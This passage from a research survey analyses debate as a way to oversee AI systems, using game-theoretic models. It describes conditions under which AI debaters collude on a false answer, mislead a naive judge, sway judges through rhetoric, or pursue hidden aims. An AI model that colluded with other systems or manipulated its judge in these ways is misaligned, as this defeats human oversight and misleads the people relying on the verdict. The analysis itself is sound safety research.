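| Each debater makes one, simultaneously | 5 | 15.6% |
| Each debater makes one, in turn | 3 | 9.4% |

Suppose a single debater makes both arguments. If any two supporting facts are enough to win, it wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two facts support it. The judge makes fewer mistakes by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two facts from the same group. A debater with three or more supporting facts always has two in one group, so it never loses wrongly. It wins wrongly only in the four cases where exactly two facts support it and both are in the same group.

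One of the best rules for simultaneous arguments arranges the facts in a circle. The second debater wins if and only if it cites a neighbour of the fact the first debater cites. In ten of the 32 cases, neither debater has an argument that is sure to win. They have to guess, as in the two-volume debate, and the right side wins half the time, which makes five errors on average.

When the debaters speak in turn, the following rule leads to only three errors.

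| First debater cites | Second debater wins by citing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If the first debater cites fact 2 and wins, the judge learns that facts 2, 3 and 5 all support it, since its opponent would otherwise have cited fact 3 or 5. The first debater wins wrongly when only facts 1 and 2 support it, or only facts 3 and 4. It loses wrongly when facts 1, 3 and 5 support it, because its opponent can then answer each one.

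The improvement comes from fitting the judge's rule to the speaking order. If the debaters spoke in turn but the judge kept the circular rule, the second speaker would win all ten doubtful cases, five of them wrongly, so the judge would again make five errors. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's rule.

Under the three-error rule, the force of a counterargument depends on the argument it answers. If the first debater cites fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the first debater wins, although each has shown one fact and all the facts matter equally. Only fact 2 counters fact 1, so replying with any other fact amounts to admitting that fact 2 supports the first debater. The first debater also wins by citing fact 3 if the second replies with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has a pair of facts like this, where neither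 counters the other.

They found signs of the same reasoning in small surveys at Tel Aviv University. In one, the debate was over whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and 38 students had to reply with one city where it had improved. Half chose Manila, while at most 21% chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels.

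Students might have thought that nearby cities have similar schools, so another survey used expert reports on television schedules for different weekdays. About 69% of 58 students thought that Wednesday's report answered Tuesday's better than Thursday's did. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, also asked students how to answer praise for the musician standing at one end of a band. About 66% preferred to criticise the musician next to him rather than one further along. These answers suggest that people take a distant counterargument as a sign that the speaker had no closer one, but they do not show that people use anything like the optimal rule.

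Glazer and Rubinstein expect real debates to follow rules that are easy to state in ordinary language, unlike their own. Suppose the five facts concern the five cities in the Bangkok question, and a rule can mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best rule for debaters who speak in turn then leads to seven errors, but there are only four if one debater speaks alone and must show two cities that are both in the Far East or both outside it.

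### Debaters who can disclose everything

Two arguments could never show the judge all five facts, but other models have no such limit. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024), an accuser and a respondent choose in turn how to inform an audience, for example by inviting experts. They choose before they know what the experts will find, and they cannot alter the findings afterwards.

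The paper compares two kinds of reply. In sequential disclosure, the second debater can only add to the information the first has revealed. In sequential obfuscation, the second debater can only blur that information, and the audience receives the blurred version. When the debaters' interests are opposed, full disclosure is an equilibrium outcome of sequential disclosure, and no disclosure is an equilibrium outcome of sequential obfuscation. Under some further assumptions about preferences, each is the only equilibrium outcome of its game.

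An example with invented numbers shows why. The audience thinks there is a 30% chance that a minister is guilty, and turns against the minister if that probability reaches 50%. An unopposed accuser could commission an inquiry that condemns every guilty minister and three in seven innocent ones. When this inquiry condemns the minister, the audience puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, so the accuser wins. This happens 60% of the time, which is twice the probability that the minister is guilty.

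If a respondent can add a second inquiry, either side can order a complete investigation, after which the accuser wins exactly 30% of the time. The accuser can therefore guarantee a win rate of at least 30%, and the respondent can prevent a higher one, so neither can gain by hiding part of the truth. With obfuscation, either side can instead ensure that the audience learns nothing. The audience's estimate then stays at 30%, and the accuser never wins.

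Speaking second gives no advantage in either case, because each side can enforce the same result from either position, so L, v and U (as defined above) are equal. Here too, equal treatment of the debaters does not guarantee accuracy, since the order favors neither side whether the audience learns everything or nothing.

Opposed interests are important to this argument. In one of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's examples with other preferences, a test shows only whether an unknown quantity is in the upper or lower half of its range. Each debater's expected utility is 1/2 with this test but only 5/12 if the audience learns the exact value, so both would prefer to leave the audience partly ignorant.

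An AI debate normally resembles disclosure, since the judge can read both debaters' statements. But a reply can act as obfuscation if it leaves the judge too confused to use what the first debater said, even though the first debater's statement is still in the transcript.

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, examine when every equilibrium fully reveals the true state of the world. The debaters, called senders, each commission an independent study, and a receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If there are two possible states and the senders choose their studies simultaneously, every equilibrium reveals the state unless the senders are indifferent between all possible combinations of studies.

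Having senders choose in turn never makes it easier to guarantee that the truth is revealed. If every subgame perfect equilibrium reveals the truth for some order of senders, then so does every equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The reverse isn't always true. For example, suppose a politician initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. Lobbyist A wins a point from lobbyist B if the politician's final estimate is between 40% and 60%, and otherwise neither wins anything. A goes first and commissions no study. B replies with a study that will move the estimate to either 20% or 80%, so the politician remains unsure whether the claim is true.

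A gets nothing, but could not have done better, because B could have answered any study with the whole truth. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves the politician unsure. It is no longer an equilibrium if both lobbyists choose at the same time, because A could then gain by commissioning a study that sometimes raises an estimate of 20% back to 50%. B can prevent this only by revealing everything. When A has to choose first, it can no longer exploit what B leaves unrevealed.

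### Debaters who prefer silence

In these models, the senders can use studies that reveal everything, and their opposed interests push them to do so. In *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008), by contrast, each speaker has one argument and may do better to withhold it. The listener does not know which of two positions suits her. She learns which one if she hears the argument for it, because that argument convinces her.

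Their laboratory experiment put the two positions at 0 and 10 on a scale, and each was equally likely to suit the listener. One speaker wanted her to choose 0 and the other wanted 10. She could choose any whole number from 0 to 10, and each player received 100 tokens minus the squared distance between her choice and that player's position. A listener who learned nothing would do best to choose 5, which gave all three players 75 tokens. If she learned which position suited her and chose it, one speaker received 100 tokens and the other received none, an average of 50. Both speakers therefore had an incentive to keep her from learning which position suited her.

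In some sessions, the listener could not tell which speaker had sent a message that failed to convince her, so she learned nothing from the failure. The rules then give these expected payoffs when both speakers decide simultaneously.

| A speaker's choice | Tokens if the other is silent | Tokens if the other speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | 87.5 | 50 |
| Stay silent | 75 | 37.5 |

The speakers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speaking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither spoke.

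Speaking in turn removes the temptation to argue if the debate stays open until nobody wants to add anything. When the first speaker's argument fails, the other speaker can reply with the opposite argument, which is then certain to convince the listener. A speaker who expects this reply keeps quiet and gets 75 tokens, because speaking first earns only 50 on average. Dickson and colleagues prove that nobody argues in equilibrium under this open-ended rule.

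A fixed number of turns weakens this deterrent, because nobody can answer the last speaker. The model then predicts that both speak, neither speaks or only the last one does, depending on what the listener can infer from failed arguments and what she believes about the speakers. The experiment did not test this version.

In the remaining sessions, the listener knew which speaker had sent each message. She could then infer from a failed argument that the opposite position suited her, so even an unanswered argument was worth only 50 tokens on average. The model predicts that the speakers will stay silent in these sessions, whether they decide simultaneously or in turn.

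The experiment had 165 participants, mostly undergraduates, in ten sessions. Each session used one of the four combinations and lasted 20 rounds, with new random groups of three in each round. In the table, the speaking rates for open-ended debates count only the first speaker's opening decision.

| What a failed argument reveals | Format | Speakers who spoke | Listeners who could learn their position, rounds 1–5 | Rounds 16–20 |
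|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simultaneous | 67.1% | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| Nothing | In turn, open-ended | 34.7% | 70.0% | 42.5% |
| The right position | Simultaneous | 33.3% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| The right position | In turn, open-ended | 33.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% |

The differences match the theory's predictions fairly well. When failed arguments revealed nothing, speaking in turn cut the speaking rate by about half. This effect took time to appear, with the share of opening speakers who made their argument falling from 51% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. The threat of a reply was also real, since second speakers answered 54 of the 60 opening arguments that failed to convince the listener, but only 6 of the 51 that succeeded.

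The exact predictions were less accurate. For the case in the first row of the table, the model predicted that everyone would speak, but participants stayed silent in about a third of decisions, with no sign of change over the session. Many said afterwards that they had stayed silent out of fairness, since silence gave everyone 75 tokens.

These speakers had a shared interest in silence because large distances reduced their payoffs so heavily. If every step on the scale had reduced the payoff by ten tokens, a speaker would have expected 50 tokens from either silence or a debate that revealed everything. A debate that rewards only winning is zero-sum, so the debaters have no such shared interest. But if AI debaters also care about something besides winning, a right of reply could encourage them to leave the judge uninformed.

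### What counts as an argument

Speaking in turn helps the judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, can weaken the guarantee in Ravindran and Cui's, and leads the speakers in Dickson, Hafer and Landa's to stay silent. Much of the difference comes from what a debater can do in a single turn. A judge who can hear only two facts gains a great deal when the lack of a reply reveals a third. If one study can settle the whole question, the judge has no missing information for a reply to supply. The consequences of silence also differ between the models, and in Glazer and Rubinstein's, a debater who cites nothing loses.

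A small change to the permitted moves can matter more than the order. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a version in which the first debater names three facts and claims they are on its side. The second debater wins if and only if it can show that one of these claims is false. A first debater with three supporting facts lists them and wins, while one with fewer must include a false claim, which its opponent exposes. The judge makes no errors and checks at most one fact. The judge also makes no errors in another version, where debaters can only tell the truth but the first debater may concede a fact to its opponent.

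The list is closer than single facts to how AI debate is meant to work. As in the debate about counting primes, the opponent only has to point to the place where a large claim fails. The second speaker's advantage is useful here, because the opponent has to hear the claim before finding the flaw in it.

The results also differ in who commits to what. In the models with inquiries and studies, the debaters commit to a way of producing evidence, and the audience believes what the evidence supports. In the debate about five facts, the judge commits to a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge could follow their three-error rule even without committing to it. If the first debater cites fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, a judge who knows both strategies puts the probability that the first side is right at 75%. If the reply is fact 2, the probability is 20%. In both cases, the judge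 has no reason to depart from the rule.

Without an announced rule, however, the debaters may settle into a different equilibrium, such as one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. The first debater cites the lowest-numbered fact that supports its side. The second cites the next fact that supports its own side or, if no later fact does, its lowest-numbered supporting fact. The judge assumes that every fact a debater skipped supports the other side, counts the facts it knows for each side, and gives ties to the first debater. When only facts 1 and 2 support the first debater, it cites fact 1 and its opponent replies with fact 3. The judge correctly infers that fact 2 also supports the first debater, counts two facts against one, and wrongly decides for the first debater. This equilibrium produces seven errors in 32 cases, more than twice as many as the best rule for the same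 order of speaking.

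## A worked model: debaters who commit to answers in turn

In most of the debates so far, the debaters had fixed sides or chose their answers without seeing each other's. If they choose in turn, a later debater can join an earlier one instead of opposing it, and may benefit from joining whether or not the earlier answer is true. Sornwanee studies this choice with an answer-commitment model in a short theoretical preprint from November 2026. In this approach, which Sornwanee calls rational alignment, the debaters' utilities stay as they are, and the question is whether the rules of their interaction can still lead the judge to the truth.

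### The two phases

A question has two possible answers, and the state of the world determines which is true. All n debaters know the state, but the judge does not. In the commitment phase, the debaters publicly choose answers one after another, each having seen the earlier choices. In the evidence phase, they present evidence for T rounds. Each piece of evidence for the false answer adds 1 to the judge's support for it, and each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ. The judge picks the answer with more support.

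The number λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. If λ is 0.2, five pieces of evidence for the truth count as much as six for the falsehood. If the truth is harder to support, perhaps because it is technical or counterintuitive, λ is negative.

The judge updates on evidence but ignores how the debaters selected it, as Kovařík and Carey's judge did with the machine parts.

A debater's utility is 1 if it is the chosen agent, plus ε if the judge's answer is right. When k debaters have committed to the winning answer, each expects 1/k instead of 1. A debater slightly prefers the judge to be right if ε is positive, and wrong if ε is negative.

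After committing, a debater does best to support its own answer in every round, because it can be chosen only if that answer wins, and ε is too small to make losing attractive. If k of the n debaters back the truth, the judge's support for it therefore grows by k(1 + λ) per round of the evidence phase, and support for the falsehood grows by n − k.

The debate must also last long enough to overcome the judge's initial opinion. Suppose two debaters disagree, λ is 0.1, and the judge initially favors the falsehood by 3. The truth gains 0.1 on the falsehood per round, so it needs more than 30 rounds to win.

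### Why a single agent fails

With only one agent, the judge has nobody else to choose, so the agent gets its 1 whatever it answers. It can also make the judge believe either answer by presenting enough evidence for it, so its decision depends only on ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent gets 1.1 for the truth and 1 for the falsehood, so it tells the truth. If ε is −0.1, it gets 0.9 for the truth and still 1 for the falsehood, so it misleads the judge, as it would for any negative ε, however small.

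The judge's reward gives the agent no reason to be honest, so the verdict depends entirely on a preference of the agent's that may be too weak to notice in other situations. Asking for more evidence doesn't help, because a judge who ignores how the evidence was selected becomes more confident with each piece.

### Two debaters

Suppose there are two debaters, λ is positive, and ε is −0.1, so both would like the judge to be wrong. If they disagree, each side presents the same amount of evidence, and the judge picks the true answer because the evidence for it counts for slightly more.

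| First commits to | Second commits to | Judge picks | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | Truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Truth | Falsehood | Truth | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Falsehood | Truth | Truth | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Falsehood | Falsehood | Falsehood | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the first debater tells the truth, the second gets 0.4 for joining it and −0.1 for opposing it, so it joins. If the first lies, the second gets 0.5 for joining it and sharing the reward for a successful lie, but 0.9 for exposing the lie and taking the whole reward. The second debater therefore tells the truth in both cases. The first foresees this and chooses between 0.4 for the truth and −0.1 for a lie, so it also tells the truth.

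If both debaters lied, each would get 0.5 instead of 0.4. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the judge benefits. Adding the second debater makes the judge's answer correct, even though neither debater wants it to be.

If λ is negative, the falsehood wins every disagreement. The same reasoning then leads both debaters to lie, even if both would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

### Three debaters

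With three debaters, the side with two supporters wins if λ is small, so the ease of supporting the truth no longer affects the verdict. If λ is 0.2, a lone truthful debater adds 1.2 per round, while its two opponents add 2. If λ is −0.2, two truthful debaters add 1.6 per round, while their opponent adds 1.

Let ε be −0.1 again. The third debater faces one of these situations.

| First two commitments | Third gets for the truth | Third gets for the falsehood | Third chooses |
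|---|---|---|---|
| Both truth | 0.233 | −0.1 | Truth |
| One of each | 0.4 | 0.5 | Falsehood |
| Both falsehood | 0 | 0.333 | Falsehood |

When the first two debaters agree, the third joins them because it would lose by itself. When they disagree, the third decides the outcome and gets half the reward either way, so its slight preference for a wrong verdict leads it to choose the false answer.

Suppose the first debater has told the truth. If the second also tells the truth, the third joins them, and the second gets one-third of the reward minus 0.1, or 0.233. If the second lies, the third sides with it against the first, and the second gets 0.5. The second therefore lies, mainly because the reward is then split between two winners instead of three, and it can count on the third debater to be the other winner.

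If the first debater has lied, the second gets 0.333 for repeating the lie. It would get 0 for telling the truth, because the third would side with the first. The second debater therefore lies whatever the first has done. The first debater expects 0 for telling the truth and 0.333 for lying, so it lies too. All three commit to the falsehood, and the judge hears no evidence against it.

If ε is 0.1 instead, the third debater sides with the truth when the first two disagree, because it gets 0.6 for the truth and 0.5 for the lie. The second debater then gets 0.433 for joining a truthful first debater and 0.1 for opposing it. If the first debater lies, the second gets 0.6 for opposing the lie and 0.333 for joining it. The first debater therefore gets 0.433 for the truth and 0.1 for a lie. All three tell the truth, and they would still do so if λ were slightly negative.

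### The theorems and a wider pattern

Sornwanee proves two theorems about which answers the debaters commit to in subgame perfect equilibrium. Both assume two answers, a long enough evidence phase, λ between −1/n and 1/n, and ε between −1/n² and 1/n². The proofs use backward induction, as in the examples above.

The paper's theorems cover only some combinations of signs, but they suggest a pattern that covers them all. This table shows the full pattern, which extends the paper's results. The argument for it follows.

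| Number of debaters | Sign of λ | Sign of ε | All debaters commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Positive | Either | Truth |
| Even | Negative | Either | Falsehood |
| Odd | Either | Positive | Truth |
| Odd | Either | Negative | Falsehood |

When the number of debaters, n, is even and λ is positive, the truth needs only n/2 supporters, because it wins an even split. Suppose n/2 debaters have already backed the falsehood, so the next debater could secure its victory by joining them. Everyone who speaks later would then join too, and the winning side would have at least n/2 + 1 members. If the next debater chooses the truth instead, the remaining debaters face the same choice and also choose the truth, which wins with exactly n/2 supporters. Debaters get more utility from being in a smaller winning group, so the next debater chooses the truth. If the falsehood has fewer than n/2 supporters,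 later debaters will keep it from winning, so joining it means losing. Truth is therefore the best choice at every point where it can still win. If λ is negative, the same argument applies to the falsehood.

With an odd number of debaters, an even split is impossible. A debater choosing between two possible winning groups still prefers the smaller one, except on the last turn. If the others are evenly divided, the last debater completes a winning group of the same size on either side, so ε determines its choice. The debaters before it foresee this and join the side it would choose.

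These comparisons depend on the limits on λ and ε. The limit on λ prevents a minority from winning through better evidence, and the limit on ε keeps a debater from giving up a larger share of the reward to change the verdict. With four debaters, the smallest difference between the relevant shares is 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.167, and ε must be smaller than 0.0625.

The limit on λ also excludes the case Irving and colleagues hoped for, where lies are much harder to defend than to refute. If λ is greater than 1, one truthful debater can defeat two liars. With three debaters and an ε of −0.1, all three then tell the truth under backward induction. The bad result for odd numbers of debaters therefore depends on the truth having at most a modest advantage.

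### If everyone commits at once

With two debaters, the order of commitment does not affect the answer. The table for two debaters shows that when λ is positive, each debater gets more by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy, and both debaters choose it even if neither sees the other's choice.

When three debaters commit simultaneously, there are two equilibria, one in which all three tell the truth and one in which all three lie. Both are stable whatever the sign of ε, because a debater who switches answers alone loses its third of the reward without changing the verdict.

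The model also has an equilibrium in which the debaters choose at random. When ε is 0.1, each tells the truth about 43% of the time, so the judge picks the right answer only 39% of the time. This is worse than a coin toss, even though all the debaters prefer a correct verdict. These figures follow from the model but are not in the paper.

Committing in turn removes this ambiguity. A debater who sees a split knows that its choice will decide the verdict, and the earlier debaters can predict what it will do. Sornwanee describes the result as more predictable and in some cases favourable. Speaking in turn leaves only the honest outcome when ε is positive, but only the dishonest one when ε is negative, a case in which simultaneous debaters might have settled on the truth.

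The honest result requires sequential moves with larger even numbers of debaters, such as four, but not with two. If four debaters commit simultaneously, unanimous lying is an equilibrium even when λ is positive, because a single truthful debater loses to three liars. Speaking in turn eliminates that equilibrium.

### Commitments as votes

In this model, the debaters' commitments work much like votes. The evidence phase determines the verdict from the number of debaters supporting each answer, and λ breaks an even split. In *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting*, Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2018) study voters who know each other's preferences and vote publicly in turn. They find that sequential voting works well with two alternatives but can elect a bad one when there are more.

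In an example from earlier work, one voter ranks three alternatives A, C, B, and the next ranks them B, A, C. Ties go to C first, then B, then A. If the first voter chooses A, the second chooses B, and B, the first voter's worst outcome, wins the tie. The first voter therefore chooses C, which wins even though both voters prefer A to C.

A third answer can also change the pattern for debates. Suppose there are four debaters, λ is positive and ε is negative. With two answers, all four would tell the truth. With three answers, two of them false, the first three debaters might each back a different one. The fourth could then get half the reward by joining any of them, and would join one backing a false answer.

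This possibility creates an equilibrium in which the judge is wrong. The first debater commits to whichever falsehood the judge initially finds more plausible, the second commits to the other falsehood, and the last two join the first. The second debater loses, but it would also lose by telling the truth, because the third would then choose the unused falsehood and the fourth would join the third. It would lose by joining the first debater too, because the last two would then tell the truth and win. This example extends the paper's model.

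These debaters care mainly about being on the winning side, unlike voters in ordinary elections, who care mainly about who wins. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes work by Callander in which sequential voting can produce a bandwagon when voters want to back the winner as well as the right candidate. Callander's voters learn from earlier votes, but the debaters already know the truth and join a bandwagon only to increase their own utility.

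The sharing rule is therefore important. Suppose every debater on the winning side received the full 1. With two debaters, a positive λ and an ε of −0.1, the second debater would get 0.9 for exposing the other's lie and 1 for joining it. It would join, and the first debater, foreseeing this, would lie, so the benefit of having a second debater would be lost. Sharing the reward prevents this by making a successful lie worth only half as much to each liar.

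### The naive judge

It is a strong assumption that the judge ignores selection, but many people make this mistake. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess, and at least three numbers in total, but could leave out the rest. The participants knew this rule.

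Suppose a participant first sees 130 and guesses "above", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100 and average 70, so the best estimate is 110. Enke found that many participants simply averaged the numbers they could see, while others corrected fully for the missing ones. Participants neglected the missing numbers more when the calculations were more complex, and a reminder about those numbers reduced the neglect by about half.

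The model's judge therefore resembles only some people. A judge who understood the game and knew that all three debaters had a negative ε would expect them to agree on a falsehood, and might pick the opposite answer. The debaters would then have a reason to change their commitments, so the equilibrium calculated above would no longer hold.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated judge if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Three debaters who share a reward for agreeing do not meet this condition. Once they all back the same answer, none of them has an incentive to show the judge what is missing.

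The value of λ also depends on the judge, since it describes how strongly evidence for each answer affects them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could change this effect. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, they rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include fallacies or anchor the reader to early information. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

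The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had selected rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

The experiment compares styles of argument, not the ease of supporting true and false answers, so it does not measure λ. But it suggests that a small λ does not reliably produce honesty. In theory, any advantage for the truth is enough when the debaters are equally matched. If the dishonest debater uses rhetoric better, however, the effective λ could become negative, and both debaters would do best to back the falsehood.

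### Looking ahead

The equilibrium also requires debaters to reason backwards from the last commitment. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*, tested 25 language models in 38 games. In some ten-round games that rewarded a player for exploiting a cooperative partner, backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time throughout.

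These games are longer than a debate with three commitments and offer different rewards, so the results do not predict how the same models would debate. They show that a model's behaviour on the last move can be hard to guess from its general ability. In the answer-commitment model, the second debater's decision depends on its guess about what the third will do. With ε at −0.1, the second should abandon a truthful first debater only if it thinks the probability that the third will support the lie is above 56%. If it is less confident, it does better to share a guaranteed reward three ways.

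The model avoids this uncertainty by assuming that everyone knows ε, the speaking order and the number of debaters. With three debaters, only the last one's ε determines the verdict. Suppose the first two have an ε of 0.1 and the third has −0.1. If the first debater tells the truth, the second would get 0.5 for lying and 0.433 for telling the truth. The first two both lie because they know what the third wants, even though they would prefer the judge to be right.

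## Debaters whose aims are unknown

The first two debaters in the last example lied only because they knew what the third one wanted. If they don't know its aims, they can't predict its choice. They must also consider what the third debater believes about their aims, what it thinks they believe about its aims, and so on without end.

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to turn such a situation into an ordinary game. Chance first draws a type for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only its own type. A strategy specifies what the player would do for every type it could have had. The players are uncertain only about an earlier move by chance, so they can use Bayes' rule to form their beliefs, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies.

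An AI system's type may have to include more than its preferences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, also include the actions it can carry out and what it can find out about the world. When there are several agents, a type also includes an agent's beliefs about the others, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on indefinitely. Present AI systems may not hold such beliefs, as the paper acknowledges, but future ones might.

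A debater's unknown aim causes different problems depending on who doesn't know it. Rivals may misjudge how the debater will respond to them. A judge may take agreement between two debaters as confirmation when both are aiming for the same wrong verdict. Even the designer who set the debater's reward may not know what aim it ended up with, because nobody fully understands how training shapes preferences. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can pursue a hidden aim without making the verdict wrong, so a correct verdict doesn't rule one out.

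### Three debaters with private aims

The answer-commitment model can show what happens when the only change is what rivals know about each other. Three debaters again commit to answers in turn, the majority wins, and the winners share a reward of 1 equally. Each debater's ε is now positive with probability p and negative otherwise, independently of the others, and only that debater knows its sign. ε is so close to zero that it matters only when two choices offer the same expected share of the reward. This extension of Sornwanee's model is not in the paper.

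As before, the third debater joins the first two if they agree. If they disagree, it gets half the reward whichever side it picks, so it follows its own ε and chooses the truth with probability p.

The second debater has to weigh a certain third of the reward against a chance of half.

| First debater's answer | Second's expected share for the truth | Second's expected share for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
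| Truth | 1/3 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Falsehood | p/2 | 1/3 |

After a true answer, the second debater joins the first if 1/3 > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. After a false answer, it opposes the first if p/2 > 1/3, or p > 2/3.

If p is below 1/3, the second debater therefore answers falsely whatever the first does. The first would get p/2, less than 1/6, for answering truly and 1/3 for answering falsely, so all three answer falsely. If p is above 2/3, the same reasoning makes all three answer truly. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the second debater copies the first and the third joins them. The first then gets 1/3 for either answer and chooses according to its own ε, so the truth wins with probability p.

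If the debaters know each other's aims, the last debater's ε determines the verdict, and the judge is right with probability p throughout. Hiding the aims can therefore make the judge either more or less accurate.

| p | Judge is right if aims are private | Judge is right if debaters know each other's aims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% |

When p is 0.8 and aims are private, a second debater who opposes a true answer is betting that the last debater has a negative ε. The expected share from this bet is only 0.1, so the second debater takes a certain share of one third instead.

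The thresholds move closer together if the debaters care more about the verdict. With an ε of either 0.1 or −0.1, all three answer truthfully when p is above about 0.57 and falsely when it is below about 0.43. With only two debaters and a positive λ, p makes no difference, because both do best by telling the truth whether their ε is positive or negative.

Small doubts about aims are harmless in this model. If everyone expects the others to have a positive ε, a 5% chance of the opposite changes nothing. In other games, small doubts can change how people play. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. Kajii and Morris (1995) describe work in which a little uncertainty about payoffs keeps players from ever playing an equilibrium that was strict without it. They also show that many games have no equilibrium that survives every small uncertainty of this kind.

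### When debaters start from different beliefs

Harsanyi's method usually assumes a common prior, with all players starting from the same probabilities for each type. The essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that we shouldn't expect AI systems from competing developers to share a prior unless the developers coordinate. Many different priors may be reasonable, and an agent learns little from observation about what others privately want.

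The essay's example is a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent demands a payment of 2 and threatens to cause damage of 10 if the target refuses. The target can't tell whether the threat is a bluff, and it pays only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If the agent thinks the target's estimate is 30%, it will bind itself to the threat, expecting to be paid. If the target's estimate is actually 10%, the target refuses, and the agent carries out the threat, leaving both worse off. With a common prior, the agent would have predicted the refusal and not made the threat.

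Different priors can also make the three debaters disagree, which never happens in equilibrium when they share a prior. Suppose the first debater is 90% sure that the third has a positive ε, the second puts this probability at 30%, and the first knows the second's estimate. The first tells the truth because it expects to share the reward with only the third, for an expected payoff of 0.45. The second then lies because it expects 0.35 from lying, slightly more than the 1/3 it would get for agreeing. Each expects the third debater to side with it, and the verdict depends on which of them is right about the third's ε.

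Debaters who share a prior can still answer falsely if that prior is badly wrong. If three debaters all have a positive ε but believe that p is 0.3, they will answer falsely, because each would prefer the judge to be right but none is confident enough that the others would too.

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* suggests that developers could agree in advance on a procedure for setting a common prior, at least for dangerous encounters. It proposes choosing the belief that best fits the evidence both sides have seen, using a measure of fit agreed beforehand. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because agents can gain by misreporting them. In the example, the target would want to understate how seriously it takes the threat. Such a procedure is easier to impose in a debate, because one organisation often trains every debater.

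### Judging without knowing what the debaters want

A judge may be able to do without these beliefs. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), Lipman and Seppi study speakers who all know the facts, address an uninformed decision maker in turn, and can prove only some of what they claim. They look for robust inference rules, which lead the decision maker to the full truth even when the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

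An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. A judge must decide whether a building cost 40, 60 or 80 million dollars. The builder speaks first and a residents' group second, and both know that it cost 60 million. One wants the judge to settle on a high figure and the other on a low one, but the judge doesn't know which wants which. The judge accepts the builder's figure unless the group proves it wrong, in which case the judge accepts whatever other figure the group names.

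Suppose the builder wants a high figure. If it claims 80, the group can produce an invoice that rules out 80 and then name 40. The builder does better by claiming 60, which the group can't disprove, so it says 60. If the builder wants a low figure instead, the same rule still leads it to say 60, because the group would respond to a claim of 40 by disproving it and naming 80.

The group only has to be able to refute each false figure, which is usually much easier than proving that 60 is right. The judge doesn't have to trust the group, which may follow a refutation with a lie of its own. The prospect of that lie deters the builder from giving a false figure, because when their interests conflict, any figure the group prefers to the truth is worse for the builder than the truth.

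Both conditions are necessary here. If nothing could disprove a cost of 80, a builder who wanted a high figure would claim it. If both sides wanted a high figure, the group would not show its invoice. Likewise, three debaters who have settled on the same false answer would not reveal evidence against it. The judge therefore still needs to know that the debaters' aims conflict over the answer.

*Partial Provability in Communication Games*, another paper by Lipman and Seppi, gives trials, lobbying, political debates and contests for control of companies as examples of such situations. In all of these, what a speaker gains depends on the decision but not directly on the facts. This also describes an AI debater that only wants to win. A debater that wants the judge to be wrong doesn't fit, because its preferred decision depends on which answer is true.

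### Aims that balance out

Another approach allows every AI system to have its own unwanted aim, as long as the aims offset one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several models before acting. Each model's utility depends on what the user does, rather than on being chosen as the winner, and may differ from the user's.

The game is a Stackelberg game with several leaders. Each model's provider commits to a conversation rule, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. The rule determines how the model replies at every point in a conversation, and the providers choose their rules simultaneously. The user then sees the rules, decides how to question the models, and acts on what she learns. She needs to know how the models behave, but she doesn't need to know their utilities.

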